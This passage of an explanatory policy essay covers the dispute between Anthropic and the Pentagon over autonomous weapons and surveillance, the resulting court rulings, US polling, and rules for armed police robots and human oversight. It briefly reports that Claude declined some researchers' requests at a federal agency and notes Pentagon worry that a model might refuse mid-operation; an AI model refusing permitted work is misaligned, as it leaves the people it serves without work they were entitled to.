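Anthropic asked for two exceptions, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho quote its reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. The company did not believe that today's most advanced models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It opposed mass surveillance of Americans as "a violation of fundamental rights". Better models could in theory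 remove the objection to the weapons, because it depends on outcomes, but the objection to surveillance is a matter of principle.

The Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that the company had to allow any use the department considered lawful. The department also worried that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

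Most respondents to Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 survey wanted robots to be able to refuse unethical orders. Such a refusal might save civilians from an unlawful attack. But soldiers who depend on software need to know beforehand what it will refuse, and a limit in a contract makes that clearer than a model that declines requests without warning.

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Hegseth formally applied it on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

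In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws. The judge called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the court's view, the government had punished the company for constitutionally protected public speech about AI policy.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the two rulings don't contradict each other. The law before the California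 court required a hostile motive. The appeals court held that the other law did not, so a reasonable fear that Claude would prove unreliable was enough. Henderson thought both laws required a hostile motive.

According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two episodes. Claude had declined some researchers' requests at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible department operation would break the company's terms of use. Another law firm's account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

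In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before issuing the formal determination, and that companies would hesitate to set safeguards if they could lose government work as a result. In mid-November the challenge was pending and the ruling still stood, so military contractors that used Claude faced legal risks.

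Neither court had to decide whether a person must approve an attack. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have limited only its own products, and by May, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. If the law is the only limit, autonomous weapons remain possible, because no treaty specifically bans them and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review.

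The June memorandum goes further against limits of this kind. According to Crowell & Moring, it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026). There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a company that could switch off a system in wartime would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to voters. But the rule also removes one of the few outside checks on how the government uses the software.

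### What Americans thought of the dispute

Two days before Trump's order, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) paraphrases the two options respondents were given. Fifty-three percent would let AI companies limit how customers use their products and rule out uses such as "domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons". Twenty-nine percent said companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. The remaining 18 percent chose neither.

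The question's wording may have helped the companies by linking their side to opposition to two uses that many Americans dislike, although it also gave a strong reason for the military's side. Asking whether a company should be able to withhold software from troops under fire would probably have produced a different split. More than half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

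Americans agreed much more about keeping a person in the decision to use lethal force than about which institution should ensure it. A large majority, 79 percent, said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22 percent named an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent named AI companies, 14 percent named the military, and 25 percent were unsure. Support for company limits therefore did not come from much trust in companies.

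### City councils and armed police robots

Police departments have fewer secrets than militaries and no foreign enemy, so elected politicians can more easily keep the power to approve their equipment. California's Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022, covers military-style equipment, including drones and remotely piloted ground robots. Before buying or using such equipment, a department must publish a policy and have an elected body, such as a city council, approve it at a public meeting. The elected body must find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians equally safe, and that the policy protects civil rights. Every year the department reports how it used the equipment, what complaints it received and what the equipment cost, and the elected body can withdraw its approval.

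AB 481 does not specify whether police may use robots to kill, so San Francisco's supervisors could authorise lethal robots and ban them a week later under the same statute. The public got a chance to object before anyone died, which Dallas residents never had. But the law leaves each local policy to set out who must approve force in an emergency and what that person must know.

Without such a law, the public may learn about a robot only when it appears. Isaacs and colleagues point out that New York's police acquired their K5 and Spot robots without authorisation or funding from the City Council, using proceeds from seized property. Isaacs and colleagues want legislatures to authorise narrowly defined types of robot for stated purposes, so that a department has to seek new approval when the technology changes.

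A 2023 survey found that US laws on robots' use of force were patchy. Federal aviation rules prohibited weapons on drones, and seven states had their own laws on the subject, but ground robots were almost unregulated. A bill in New York would have banned robots from using force, while one in California would have left the approval of armed robots to local authorities.

Extending the rules for officers to robots would fill part of the gap, but Isaacs and colleagues warn against copying all of them. They separate rules that restrain the police from rules that give them powers. A rule against holding someone for an unreasonably long time protects people equally well from an officer or a robot. But officers may pat down a suspect's clothes during a stop because the suspect could have a weapon and hurt them, and a robot has no such reason to search anyone.

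### A supervisor's lock and a second check

Isaacs and colleagues consider autonomous weapons for police a "non-starter" and think there is a strong case against arming police robots at all. They argue that any city that does arm robots should hold them to stricter standards than officers. The city might allow a robot to use force only where it could replace deadly force with something less deadly. The robot's software should also lock the operator out of the weapon until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that the use follows the rules. An independent public review should follow every use.

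The lock would let the supervisor stop the operator from firing. However, the supervisor may be watching the same unclear video, and may feel pressure to unlock the weapon quickly when a hostage is in danger. A good policy would also have to specify what the supervisor must check.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone makes a decision based on it.

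The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The most likely justification is speed. In the London trials of face recognition, officers lost some people in the crowd after deciding to stop them, and a second check would have added to the delay. But most of the people they did stop were the wrong ones, so this exception could remove the check where it would be most useful. The Act does not cover military systems.

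The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. The rule covers ICE, the immigration agency that plans to buy robot dogs. It requires some human input but doesn't require that input to be careful. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a 2026 revision of the policy also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are recorded.

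In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that waivers under the policy need no independent review and no notice to Congress or the public, and never expire. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he says. The Pentagon's directive can also be waived, but only by the department's second-highest official and only for urgent military need.

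Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Isaacs and colleagues would also give vendors the means to disable or take back robots that a police department misuses. Their proposal is almost the opposite of the June memorandum on national security systems. The difference is partly justified, because a police department that loses a robot can send officers or wait, while a military unit may lose its defences in the middle of an attack.

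### Who pays when a robot causes harm

The rules differ most in the protections they give people. The table compares whether a person must be involved when a machine is used, what that person must understand, who can refuse, and who is liable for harm.

| Rule or proposal | Presence | Understanding | Power to refuse | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for each attack | Tests and training, with no minimum for an attack | Senior officials can reject a weapon | Existing law |
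| ICRC proposal | Supervision of permitted weapons | Users must be able to foresee the effects | A supervisor can switch the weapon off | Existing law |
| Anthropic's contract terms | No fully autonomous weapons using Claude | Not specified | The company can refuse a use | Contract only |
| AB 481 | Left to local policy | Public policies and annual reports | Elected politicians can reject equipment | No new right to compensation |
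| EU two-person rule | Two people before anyone acts on a match | Competence and training | Either can decline to confirm | No new right to compensation |
| Isaacs and colleagues' proposals | Operator and supervisor | The supervisor certifies that the rules are met | The supervisor can keep the weapon locked | Public reviews, claims against vendors and compensation |

Liability is the weakest point in most of these laws, directives and treaties. A person injured by an American police robot would first have to overcome *qualified immunity*, a doctrine that protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Courts usually look for an earlier ruling on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued over injuries from a police dog. An earlier case had established that officers may not release a dog on someone who is lying down, but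 it did not help him because he had been sitting with his hands raised.

Cases involving robots will keep presenting facts that no court has considered. Any new sensor, weapon or degree of autonomy could give a court a reason to find that no earlier case applies. Victims might therefore sue the manufacturer instead and argue that the robot's design failed to allow for a foreseeable danger.

It would still be hard to prove what went wrong inside the software. Isaacs and colleagues discuss several ideas from the law on self-driving cars. A court could compare the robot's safety with that of similar products, without asking whether anyone was careless. If the victim did nothing wrong, the court could also infer from the accident that the software was probably faulty, and leave the manufacturer to produce evidence that it wasn't. These ideas suit a patrol robot that runs over a child's foot,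 but they are less suitable for an armed robot, because an operator usually intends the harm it does. The court then has to judge the operator's decision as well as the machine.

Isaacs and colleagues expect some harm to go without remedy even under good rules, so they also propose compensating victims outside the courts. Such a scheme could pay a family quickly without making it prove who was at fault. It would not meet Sparrow's demand that somebody be held responsible for a death, so a city would still need the public review to find out who gave the order and why.
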